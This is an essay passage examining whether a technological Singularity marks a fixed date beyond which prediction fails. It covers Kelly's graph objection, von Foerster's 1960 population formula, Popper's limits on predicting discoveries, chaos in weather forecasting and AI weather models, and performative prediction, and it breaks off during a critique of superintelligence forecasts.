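Den Otter was right that an event can have a fixed date even if everyone's horizon moves. But a fixed date does not make an event a Singularity in the sense of an end of foresight, since the next solar eclipse has one too.

### Kelly's four objections

The best-known version of the moving-horizon view is *The Singularity Is Always Near* by Kevin Kelly, the journalist who had interviewed Vinge for *Wired*. Kelly posted it on his website, The Technium, in 2006 and reposted it twenty years later with a note calling a technological singularity "an ongoing illusion".

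Kelly begins with Kurzweil's hope that people who live until the Singularity will become immortal. He replies that superintelligence might not be able to overcome death quickly, and that human selves might not transfer well to new bodies. Neither objection concerns our ability to predict the future. He then asks whether humans are clever enough to set off an intelligence explosion. A chimp is far smarter than an ant but cannot make a mind smarter than its own. Humans might be able to copy their own intelligence but not improve on it, or might only be able to imagine doing so. If so, the Singularity will not come, at least by that route, but that is no reason to think its date moves.

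The objection that gave the essay its title is about graphs. Kelly argues as follows:

1. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost flat for a long time and then shoots up near the end.
2. It does this wherever the chart ends, so the vertical part always seems to be happening about now.
3. Plotting the curve on logarithmic scales does not help, because such a chart also has its singularity at time zero, which is the present.
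4. Franklin would therefore have concluded in 1800 that the Singularity was happening then, and so would anyone else at any other time. (Franklin died in 1790, but anyone with graph paper would do.)

He concludes that the Singularity has always been near and always will be, which makes the idea meaningless. An update to the essay includes charts by Philip Winston of a curve that rises almost vertically at its right-hand edge. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, the part that was steep looks flat and a new steep part appears.

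Kelly's last objection, which he considers the most important, is that people can recognize a transition of this kind only afterwards. He imagines a caveman trying to tell his friends that they have just begun to talk, and being asked whether he has finished with that bone. Kelly also expects that a real "phase shift" will happen in the coming century and that the people living through it will not notice.

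This does not fit well with the argument about graphs, because a shift that people recognize only later still has a date, even if a rough one, and that date doesn't move with the observer. People also sometimes notice the transitions they are living through. In 1995 the internet's enthusiasts were loud enough to provoke Stoll's column.

### What the charts show

Kelly is right about exponential growth on an ordinary chart. If a quantity grows at a constant rate g, its value s years ago, as a fraction of its value today, is

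$$\frac{X(t-s)}{X(t)} = e^{-gs}$$

The date t does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so the curve has the same shape from every point. Suppose something doubles every ten years. The curve is at half its final height ten years before the chart ends, and at a quarter twenty years before. The last decade always accounts for half the height, whether the chart stops in 1900 or 2000, so where the curve looks steep depends on where the chart ends.

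In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Edward Felten argues that computing's doubling every 18 months is remarkably fast but still only exponential, so it gives no reason to expect a literal singularity.

An exponential makes a straight line when only the vertical scale is logarithmic. Kelly mistakenly says this happens when both scales are. The chart he was discussing, Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", does use two logarithmic scales, but it plots how long ago each major event in the history of life and technology happened against how much time passed before the next one. The points fall along a straight line, and the time between events gets shorter towards the present.

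A logarithmic scale of "years ago" gives the stretch from a million to 100,000 years ago as much room as the stretch from 1,000 to 100 years ago. An author who picks about three important events for each such stretch, just to fill the page evenly, might choose events from 1,000,000, 464,000, 215,000 and 100,000 years ago, and so on down to 1,000, 464, 215 and 100. The gap after each event is about 54% of its distance from the present, so the points form a straight line. The same method would have produced the same line in 1800, but pointing to 1800. People remember recent events better and consider more of them important, so a real list can easily favor them in this way without anyone intending it.

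Kelly shows that something like this may have happened. Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to 2006, the Singularity appeared to have arrived.

But Kelly goes too far when he says that any such chart will show a singularity now. If important events had come at steady ten-year intervals, the line would be flat. Redrawing the chart as of an earlier year can also distinguish a biased list from a real acceleration towards a fixed date. Suppose each event had come halfway between the previous one and 2030, so that events fell in 1230, 1630, 1830, 1930, 1980 and 2005. Someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have found that the most recent complete gap was 400 years. Her line would have levelled off, giving her no reason to think a singularity was happening then.

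Kelly's objection therefore works against arguments based on charts of hand-picked events or the steep end of an exponential, but not against those based on a measured quantity whose growth rate itself rises.

### Growth with a fixed date

When *The Singularity Is Always Near* was reposted on Hacker News in February 2026, one reader called its argument a bit of a straw man. The reader accepted that infinity is always equally far away on an exponential curve, but objected because mathematical models of the Singularity, and long-run economic history, involve rising growth rates.

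Felten wrote that almost nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment below Felten's post. He wrote that world population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. At those rates, a population takes about 70,000, 7,000, 700 and 70 years to double.

This is hyperbolic growth, as in Sandberg's equation with φ above 1, and an observer can use the current growth rate to calculate when it will end. In the simplest case the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left, so growth of 10% a year means that ten years remain. Observers a century apart should calculate the same date. This method doesn't work for exponential growth, because the rate is the same everywhere on the curve.

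The classic example appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, began with the usual assumption that crowding slows population growth. They thought this held for fruit flies in a milk bottle but perhaps not for people, who can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population may be better at dealing with nature. They therefore let the growth rate increase with population. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, similarly explains that people differ from bacteria in a dish because they can think, and so can find ways to feed more people.

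Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the resulting equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where N is the number of people and t the year. The typical error was about 7%. As t approaches 2026.87 the denominator goes to zero and the population to infinity. That point falls on Friday 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's 115th birthday. The statistical uncertainty they reported was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke.

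For 1960, 66.87 years remain in the formula. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of about 2.8 billion. For 2020, only 6.87 years remain, so the same steps give 6.74 and a population of 26.6 billion.

| Year | Population by the formula | Real population | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
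| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% |

Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated how well earlier rulers could have done with the formula and the population evidence up to their own time. Charlemagne would have found the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimates close in on one date and do not follow the observer, which is the opposite of what Kelly said about Franklin. (Charlemagne had no such evidence, of course. The figures for his time are modern reconstructions.)

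Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, extends the exercise to the world economy. The economy's doubling time fell for most of history, and Alexander writes that an Egyptian, a Roman, a medieval Burgundian or a Victorian with modern methods would each have projected infinite output around the early twenty-first century. These projections are not fully independent of the population curve, because estimates of ancient output rest largely on population estimates.

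The fixed date is also less firm than the quoted uncertainty suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the formula and notes that a doomsday around 2100, with a somewhat higher exponent, also fits reasonably well. The date is the same for every observer who uses the same curve, but observers can choose different curves.

Whether the prediction horizon moves can depend on the kind of growth. Suppose, for illustration, that people can foresee the world until it has doubled once. If it doubles every 35 years, someone in 1900 can see as far as 1935, and someone in 1950 as far as 1985. The horizon is always 35 years away, so there is no date at which unpredictability begins. If growth is hyperbolic and would become infinite in 2030, each doubling takes half of the remaining time. Someone in 1830 can see 100 years ahead, someone in 1930 can see 50, and someone in 1980 only 25. The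 horizon shrinks towards a fixed date, as Vinge's claim requires. But nobody has shown that people can foresee a fixed number of doublings, and a forecaster who knew the growth formula could presumably see further.

### Why population left the curve

On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people. Accounts differ about when population departed from the formula. Alexander says it left the hyperbolic path in 1961. But Umpleby titled a 1987 letter in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead in 1994. The plot in *End of the world in 2026?* shows the departure around 2000.

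World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, then declined to about 1.8% in 1980 and 1% in 2020. The formula required the rate to keep rising, and the real rate fell below the required one during the 1970s. The total population was above the formula's figure by then, so it took longer to fall behind. In 1994 the formula matched the total almost perfectly, though the population was growing only half as fast as the formula required. Anyone who checked only the total that year would have thought the forecast was very accurate, about thirty years after the growth rate had stopped rising.

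The curve could not hold indefinitely, because even with unlimited food, a population cannot double much faster than people can grow up and have children. By 2020 the formula implied a doubling time of about three and a half years. Few countries have ever sustained natural growth of 4% a year, so births alone could hardly have matched the formula much beyond 2000.

In fact, the break came sooner because people chose to have fewer children than they could have fed. The world average fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. According to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), by 2026 it was probably below the level that keeps a population constant, which had never happened before, even during wars or pandemics.

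Alexander describes the feedback loop that this change interrupted. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. After the change, extra wealth went into machines and a higher standard of living instead of more children. Alexander notes that a tractor does the work of many people but "can't invent things", so the loop broke. The doubling time of the world economy stopped falling around the same time. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop, because money could then buy more researchers directly. Growth might return to a hyperbolic path until it met some other limit, but the old population figures could not be used to predict when.

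Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that humanity needed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to avoid the outcome their formula predicted, and that holding the population steady would mean reducing the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says he discussed the original paper with von Foerster, who had meant it partly to show how hopeless a fixed model is for a system that regulates itself.

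The failure of a fixed model did not make population unpredictable. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, within about 3% of the actual number and much closer than the formula's 6.9 billion. People with a better model could forecast population beyond the date at which the equation becomes infinite, and some did so before the formula was published.

### Claims that it has already happened

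If each age has its own point beyond which it cannot predict, a Singularity may already have happened. The statistician Cosma Shalizi says in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that one has, and that "we call it 'the industrial revolution'". He finds the usual signs in that period, including technological growth that defeated long-range extrapolation even by geniuses, a disorienting transformation of human life, and the fusion of people with machines. He also finds vast, inhuman systems for processing information in the form of markets and bureaucracies. He writes that all of this was over by the end of 1918.

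Of the claims that a Singularity has already happened, this one is perhaps the most likely to be more than a change of definition, because it has a plausible onset. For most of the thousand years before 1700, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that people would travel, farm and light their homes in much the same way fifty years later. The same forecast made in 1850 would have failed badly, but that shows only that one baseline failed. Shalizi would also need to show that informed people in 1850 could not have done better with another baseline, such as expecting railways to keep spreading, and that foresight recovered after 1918, if the Singularity was over by then. Alexander mentions a further difficulty, raised by Christiano, that world output may have followed one hyperbola through the industrial revolution without a break. If so, forecasters had no change in the pattern to miss,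 although the argument depends on some heavily processed graphs.

In *the singularity*, the science-fiction writer Terry Bisson places the event within the lifetimes of our parents and grandparents. His mother's generation was born into a world of firelight and horses and died in one "knit together electronically", while his own will die in the world it was born into. He believes change has followed an S-curve that is already flattening. This is a claim about how much life changed. To support a claim about foresight, Bisson would have to show that forecasts ten or twenty years ahead were worse in about 1910 than in 1810 or 1980. If they were, the point of unpredictability moved closer and then receded, unlike the permanent wall Vinge described.

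In September 1998 Sullivan sent the Extropians a message headed "Singularity: been there, done that". He argued that companies are already superhuman intelligences. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and a chief executive bases decisions on more thinking than any one brain could do. Markets dissolve and recombine companies all the time. He wrote that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the Singularity has happened, or we are in it, thanks to language, money, writing and law.

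Vinge had heard something similar in 1982, when a member of a conference audience told him that a Singularity of merged people and organizations had happened centuries ago. Sullivan's companies meet part of Vinge's definition, since they do intellectual work that no individual can. It is more doubtful that they far exceed the best human minds at most such work. People also forecast what companies will do. Competitors, lenders and customers depend on these forecasts, and a person can expect Boeing to deliver a 747 without understanding every part of it. Sullivan's claim would need evidence that ordinary people lost this ability at some time, and it is hard to say when that could have been, because the causes are as old as language and law.

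Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) comes closest to the idea that the early internet was a Singularity. Uploaded passengers on a tiny starship argue about whether the Singularity has occurred. One dates it to 1969, when the first packets passed between two computers on the network that became the internet, and says that everyone has since lived in a universe that nobody before then could have predicted. Another calls the whole idea of a Singularity recycled religion.

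The passenger gives a precise date and a checkable claim, but the record of forecasts counts against the claim. Licklider and Taylor described much of on-line life in 1968, the year before those packets. Forecasters missed much else, but to support the passenger's date, they would have to have done better before 1969 than after it when looking equally far ahead. The 1982 videotex report, whose forecast for 1998 was roughly correct, is some evidence that they did not.

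Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who worked on digital contracts and currencies, objected to the entire idea because such claims are so loose. In a 2011 blog post, he wrote that if a Singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", as is most of the weather. Futurists have always been bad at predicting the future, so he asked what was new about an unpredictable one. In the comments, he added that hardly anyone in the early 1950s had foreseen the sexual revolution. He called such changes "unpredictably unpredictable", whereas believers in the Singularity claim to know in advance where prediction will end.

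One reader replied that people have plenty of models of markets and weather that do much better than treating every outcome as equally likely. This is true. Share prices, for example, tend to rise over the long run, and their swings have a known pattern, with more extreme days than a bell curve would give. But most of this knowledge is already part of the baseline. Hardly anyone can reliably forecast next month's share prices better than by assuming that the long-run average will continue, so the prediction horizon for them is very short and has been for as long as there have been stock exchanges.

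Szabo's comparison is therefore a strong objection to anyone who counts unpredictability alone as a Singularity. It is weaker against Vinge, who claimed that the change would be new and affect far more than prices. The stock market would be a useful picture of what Vinge had in mind only if, from some particular time on, questions that people can now answer fairly well, such as how many people will be alive in ten years, became as hard to answer as what share prices will be next month.

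## Limits on prediction that hold at all times

More training does little to improve forecasts of next month's share prices, because traders have usually acted on any good evidence before a forecaster can use it. Philosophers have argued that a similar limit applies to scientific discoveries, and meteorologists have found signs of one in the weather. If they are right, some unpredictability is built into what is being forecast. But a Singularity must also have a beginning, so it matters whether any of these limits began at a particular time.

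### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against theories such as Marx's, which claim to have found laws of history and use them to predict its next stages. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the summary from Popper's preface. It begins with this argument:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
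2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

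Only the second premise needs defending. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface, quotes Popper's reason for the premise: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Popper admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had one. It was meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, the predictor would have to do the work that produces the result, and by then the result would no longer be in the future.

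If the proof works, it also applies to a superhuman machine that tries to predict its own discoveries. It does not rule out one predictor forecasting what another will find, as a teacher can often do with what her pupils will work out within a week. Popper therefore applied the proof to society as a whole, because nobody outside society already knows what it will discover.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel because he has just done so. According to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, this "radical conceptual innovation" is one of four sources of unpredictability that MacIntyre found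 in human affairs.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's argument depends on a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has it now. This does not show that there will be any such knowledge, or that nobody can predict what people will come to accept. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know an answer he doesn't know. That is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. The essay accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably go on shaping history, but it bases this on past experience rather than logic.

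A more damaging objection is that a forecaster can predict that people will solve a problem, roughly when, and with what effect, without knowing the solution. Mises Wire mentions people in the early twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a set. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have said that within a few generations people would move heavy loads with far less effort, and that villages would then trade more. That forecast gives a function, a rough date and a social effect without describing a wheel. It would also have come true if people had tamed oxen and built better sledges. Similarly, some early forecasts of networking were right about the function but wrong about the technology that would perform it.

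People can sometimes guess the content of a discovery too. Two astronomers independently predicted Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found the planet within about a degree of where one of the astronomers had said it would be. Nobody knew beforehand that it was there, so this doesn't contradict Popper's argument, which is about what people can *know* in advance. A useful forecast needs only probabilities more accurate than the baseline.

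Forecasters may also be able to predict rough dates for inventions, because several people often make the same invention at about the same time. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) names five inventors of the electric telegraph, four of photography and three of logarithms. Such coincidences would be rare if each invention had depended on one person's unforeseeable insight. More likely, the necessary parts had become available for several people to combine, so a forecaster who tracked the parts could have estimated a date. Kelly compiled his examples afterwards, so while they show that the timing had causes someone could have tracked, they don't show that anyone did so successfully.

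The objection works only when somebody has already stated the problem. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while experimenting with electrical discharges in glass tubes, and within months doctors were using them to photograph broken bones. A forecaster in 1890 could have said that physicists would find surprising things and that some of these would be useful in medicine, but little more. Nobody can describe a discovery in advance if it depends on ideas nobody has had yet, but this limit is narrower than Popper's conclusion suggests.

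This leaves a great deal predictable. Popper said that he had ruled out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it. He accepted that economists can predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. MacIntyre thought that much of social life is predictable because people keep to timetables, and because statistical patterns, such as people catching more colds in winter, hold even when nobody can explain them.

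People have never been able to describe future discoveries in advance. This limit applied to Stone Age toolmakers, to Malthus in 1798, and to people writing about the internet in 1995. If it were enough for a Singularity, people would have been living in one for as long as they have been inventing things.

### Small errors that grow

Maxwell's balanced rock shows how a tiny push can decide a large outcome. In some systems this happens all the time, not only at special points. Mathematicians call a system sensitive to initial conditions if two nearly identical starting states usually develop into very different ones. According to *Lyapunov exponents*, a set of UC Santa Cruz course notes, the distance between the two states grows exponentially while both remain within a limited range. Such a system is called chaotic. Exactly the same starting state always leads to the same future, so no chance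 is involved.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every *D* days. If the initial error is *e*, then after *n* doublings it is *e* × 2ⁿ. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest tolerable size, *E*. This gives the horizon

$$T = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{E}{e}\right)$$

Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who did most to make chaos known, gave an example with a doubling time of four days, which *Lorenz’s View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) quotes. An initial error of 1 °C grows to 4 °C in eight days, which he considered tolerable, and to 32 °C in twenty days, which he did not. In one weather model of the early 1980s, errors doubled faster, in 2.0 to 2.5 days. With a doubling time of two days and a tolerable error of 4 °C, the formula gives these horizons:

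| Initial error | Doublings before it reaches 4 °C | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 2 | 4 days |
| 0.1 °C | 5.3 | 10.6 days |
| 0.01 °C | 8.6 | 17.3 days |
| 0.001 °C | 12.0 | 23.9 days |

Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only about 20 days, because an error that doubles every two days grows 1,024-fold in that time. Li and Ding (2011), in *Relationship between the predictability limit and initial error in chaotic systems*, found the same pattern in two standard chaotic models, where the forecast horizon changed in proportion to the logarithm of the initial error. A forecast for a year ahead would require an initial error below about 10⁻⁵⁴ °C, far smaller than any thermometer could measure.

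The formula also assumes that the forecaster's model is perfect. *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability*, from the American weather and ocean agency NOAA, reports that when one number in a simple chaotic model is slightly wrong, better measurements no longer extend the horizon indefinitely. If a faulty model introduces an error of 0.01 °C on the first day, for instance, even a perfect measurement of the starting state gives a horizon of only about 18 days.

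In this picture, there is no fixed limit on how far ahead we can predict, because a perfect model and ever better measurements could extend the range as far as anyone liked. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that the atmosphere does have such a limit. It contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the larger motions.

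For example, suppose that forecasters who miss everything smaller than 1,000 km can predict the large patterns for 7 days, and that observing features down to 500 km adds 3.5 days, down to 250 km another 1.75, and so on, with each gain half the last. The total approaches 14 days but never exceeds it, however small the features that forecasters observe. Lorenz's own calculation gave limits of about an hour for motions the size of a single cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

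According to *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere*, the two-week limit originally came not from this calculation but from a 1966 report by a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney, who was helping to make the case for an expensive international research programme. Three computer models were suitable. Errors did not grow in one, doubled in ten days in another, and doubled in five days in the third. The committee adopted the five-day figure, which made forecasts one week ahead look promising and forecasts a month ahead nearly hopeless, with two weeks on the borderline. Lorenz's 1969 model left out several important processes, including friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms. When he revisited it in 1984 with a different assumption about how energy is divided among motions of different sizes, weather features around 1,000 km across became predictable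 for about four days instead of one.

### Tests with AI weather models

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested the two-week limit using GraphCast, an AI forecasting model trained on decades of weather records. They ran a forecast from the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state, compared it with the weather that followed, and had a computer adjust the starting state until the forecast fitted better. They did this for two starting times each day of 2020, 732 in all.

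The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. Vonich and Hakim then fitted 61 of the forecasts over 32 days, using more precise arithmetic. These forecasts still had detectable skill after 33 days and met a common standard for practical usefulness until day 27.5. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

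Nobody could have used these starting states at the time, because finding them required knowing the following month's weather. They also partly compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

AI weather models also seem to lack the mechanism behind Lorenz's ceiling. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that very small errors grow unusually fast in physics-based models but not in AI models. They trace this difference to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The AI models learn the average effect of these motions on large patterns without the errors that come with them.

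Pangu-Weather has four versions, each with a different time step. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much more like they do in physical models, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar gap in four other recent AI models, in which errors spread to larger motions but the rapid early growth of very small errors was largely missing.

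Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, not with another run of the same model. They suggest that small errors may have only a weak effect on large patterns. Durran and Gingrich (2014) provide some independent support, concluding from physical simulations that errors in the large patterns may often be what limits forecasts of regional weather.

They may be right about the atmosphere, but the experiment does not settle the question. A search that uses the following month's weather can adjust the starting state to make up for small disturbances that no instrument detected. So the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have made a good 30-day forecast from the evidence obtainable on the first day, which is what matters for structural unpredictability. There may well be a ceiling, but two weeks now looks more like an estimate of it than a proven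 limit.

Forecasters can still predict general weather patterns beyond the horizon, because a chaotic system stays within a limited range. They can expect July in Chicago to be warmer than January and can estimate how many days it will rain, but not which days.

As far as anyone knows, errors in an estimate of the atmosphere's state would have grown about as fast in 1800 as in 1995, so this limit didn't begin at a particular time either. Forecasts have still become useful further ahead. Lorenz said in 2007 that useful day-to-day forecasts had reached one week, which he had not expected, and that they might reach two weeks in another twenty years or so.

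It is less clear how far this applies to technology, because nobody has measured a doubling time for errors in forecasts of inventions. Small accidents certainly matter to individual inventors and companies, but Kelly's list suggests that many inventions arrive regardless of them. If Samuel Morse had given up, the telegraph would still have had four other inventors. Chaos may therefore make it hard to predict who will succeed and which technical standard will win, without making it hard to predict the general kind of invention that is coming.

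### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike the weather, people react to forecasts. McDonough argues that Marx helped defeat his own prediction by publishing it, because capitalists could read about the faults of their system and correct them. Researchers now call such predictions *performative*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes them as common wherever a model makes predictions about people. For example, a doctor who predicts an illness in time may prevent it, and the prediction then looks wrong in the patient's record.

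Gordon and Helmer thought that a forecaster could always find a probability that stays true once she announces it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani had studied the same problem in 1954, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains the condition they found. If *R(x)* is the probability that results from announcing *x*, an accurate announcement must exist when *R* is continuous, so that a small change in the announcement never makes the result jump. The curve of *R* starts at or above the diagonal *R(x) = x*, where the announcement is accurate, and ends at or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

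Suppose that a road has a 90% chance of being jammed if nobody expects a jam, and that each percentage point in the published forecast keeps enough drivers away to lower that chance by half a point. A forecast of 90% would then be wrong, because it lowers the chance to 45%, but a forecast of 60% would be accurate, because it lowers the chance to 60%. If instead all drivers stay at home whenever the forecast is 50% or more, no forecast can be accurate, because any forecast of at least 50% guarantees a clear road and any lower one guarantees a jam. Real drivers differ in how cautious they are, so as a group they usually respond more gradually.

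The forecaster still has to find the right value, which requires knowing how people will respond. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the prediction as a cause of the outcome and tries to estimate its effect from data. If she has always made the same forecast in the same circumstances, the effect of the forecast is hard to separate from the effect of the circumstances. She can learn more if her forecasts have varied for reasons unrelated to the circumstances. With a new technology, there may be no earlier forecasts to learn from.

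Even a forecaster who knows how her forecast will affect the outcome may have an incentive to announce an inaccurate probability. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that the forecast with the best expected score usually differs from the true probability once it has been announced. Suppose the true probability is 20% plus half of whatever she announces. The accurate announcement is 40%, and its average squared error is 0.24. If she announces 0% instead, the true probability is 20% and her average squared error is 0.20. The inaccurate forecast scores better because announcing it makes the event less likely and the outcome less uncertain.

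Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if announced. If everyone hears that a bank is safe, they leave their money in it and it survives, but if they hear that it will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The forecaster can't choose between these announcements on accuracy alone. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can efficiently find predictions that influence the outcome and still match it on average, but warns that such predictions are not always desirable.

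An opponent's reaction to a forecast is harder to allow for than a driver's or a depositor's. One of MacIntyre's sources of unpredictability is what he calls the game-theoretic character of social life. Each side tries to predict the other while hiding its own plans, so a general who learns what the enemy expects will do something else. His response can change every time the forecast does, so there may be no stable pattern to learn.

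A forecaster can avoid the problem by keeping her prediction private, or ignore it if too few people will act on the prediction to affect the outcome. Forecasts of technology are often public and influential, but their influence may make them more accurate. Chip companies planned their research around Moore's law for decades, partly because each expected its competitors to keep pace with it. This probably helped the law last.

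People have acted on predictions since they first consulted oracles and planned for war. More forecasts are public now, and they spread faster, so predictions that change their own outcomes may be a bigger practical problem than they were in 1800. But no date marks the point when forecasters lost the ability to allow for people's reactions.

### What changes if discovery speeds up

A limit that has always existed might still come closer. Popper's argument is about discoveries, not years, so faster discovery could shorten the time ahead that people can foresee. Suppose that unforeseen discoveries big enough to ruin a certain kind of forecast arrive at random, on average once every 50 years. The chance that none arrives within *t* years is then

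$$e^{-t/50}$$

which falls to one half after about 35 years. If such discoveries came ten times as often, it would fall to one half after three and a half years. The limit would be the same in principle, but a forecast for twenty years ahead would have gone from fairly safe to almost worthless.

This reply is reasonable and could explain why the future seems harder to predict in some periods than in others, but it does not by itself establish when a singularity would begin. If important discoveries arrive at a steady rate, the prediction horizon stays the same distance away. If the rate grows exponentially, the horizon moves closer gradually, and no particular year stands out. Only hyperbolic growth, which world population followed for a time, would bring the horizon all the way to the present at a definite date.

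Faster discovery can also make forecasting easier. When progress consists of many small, independent steps, the surprises tend to cancel out. If an average of 4 such steps happen per decade, the number in a given decade will typically differ from that average by about 2, or 50%. With an average of 400, the typical difference is about 20, or 5%. The total is then proportionally easier to predict, even if nobody can describe any of the steps in advance. This may be partly why Moore's law held for so long, and why Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000 were most accurate in computing and communication, where progress was especially fast.

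The reply is strongest for single discoveries that change everything at once, since these do not average out. Anyone defending it would have to show that such discoveries have become more frequent and that forecasters have not improved fast enough to compensate. Vinge's claim does not depend on either point, because the limit he had in mind would begin with the first superhuman minds.

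## Vinge's argument that superhuman minds end foresight

Vinge's argument is about what any human can know, however well informed. If it works, it shows that the future becomes unpredictable from some point on, and that no human forecaster could remove this unpredictability. The Singularity claim needs both. The limits on prediction that Popper and Lorenz described don't begin at any particular point.

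### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge illustrated the difference between ordinary progress and a Singularity by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish, in a passage that his friend Max More (2024) quotes in a tribute. Vinge thought that if a time machine brought Twain to 1997, you could explain to him in a day or two everything about how the world works, and he would love it. A goldfish given the same explanations would remain "permanently clueless".

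The internet was part of the world of 1997, so it is among the things Vinge thought Twain could have understood. Twain knew the telegraph and the telephone, and somebody could have told him that the wires now joined machines that store pages and show them on a screen. In a story published in 1898, he had already described a "telelectroscope", attached to the world's telephone lines, that let anybody watch and discuss events in distant places. He could not have designed a router after two days, but neither could most people who used the internet in 1997. By Vinge's test, then, the early internet was not a Singularity even for a man born in 1835, and still less for an American pensioner in 1995.

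But the test is about understanding something that already exists, with help from someone who can explain it. It does not measure foresight. In 1900 Twain could not have forecast the world of 1997 in much detail, and nor could a goldfish. If failing to see a century ahead were enough for a Singularity, the two would be on the same side of the line. To get from the goldfish to the end of prediction, the argument needs more steps:

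1. People will create minds far more intelligent than their own.
2. These minds will drive technical progress, and so decide much of what happens.
3. A mind cannot understand another that is far more intelligent than itself.
4. People cannot predict what they cannot understand.
5. Therefore, once such minds exist, people cannot predict the future.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because even their most careful extrapolations now soon led to something unknowable. This describes those writers' experience of trying to imagine the future. Vinge did not lay out his argument in the steps above, but showing that the wall is really there would require them.

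### Whether such minds will come

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that they would then quickly far surpass it. He criticizes a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such a forecast needs very strong evidence, and that past experience is evidence against it, because good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip makers' research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so they sustained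 Moore's law only by putting far more money and people into it.

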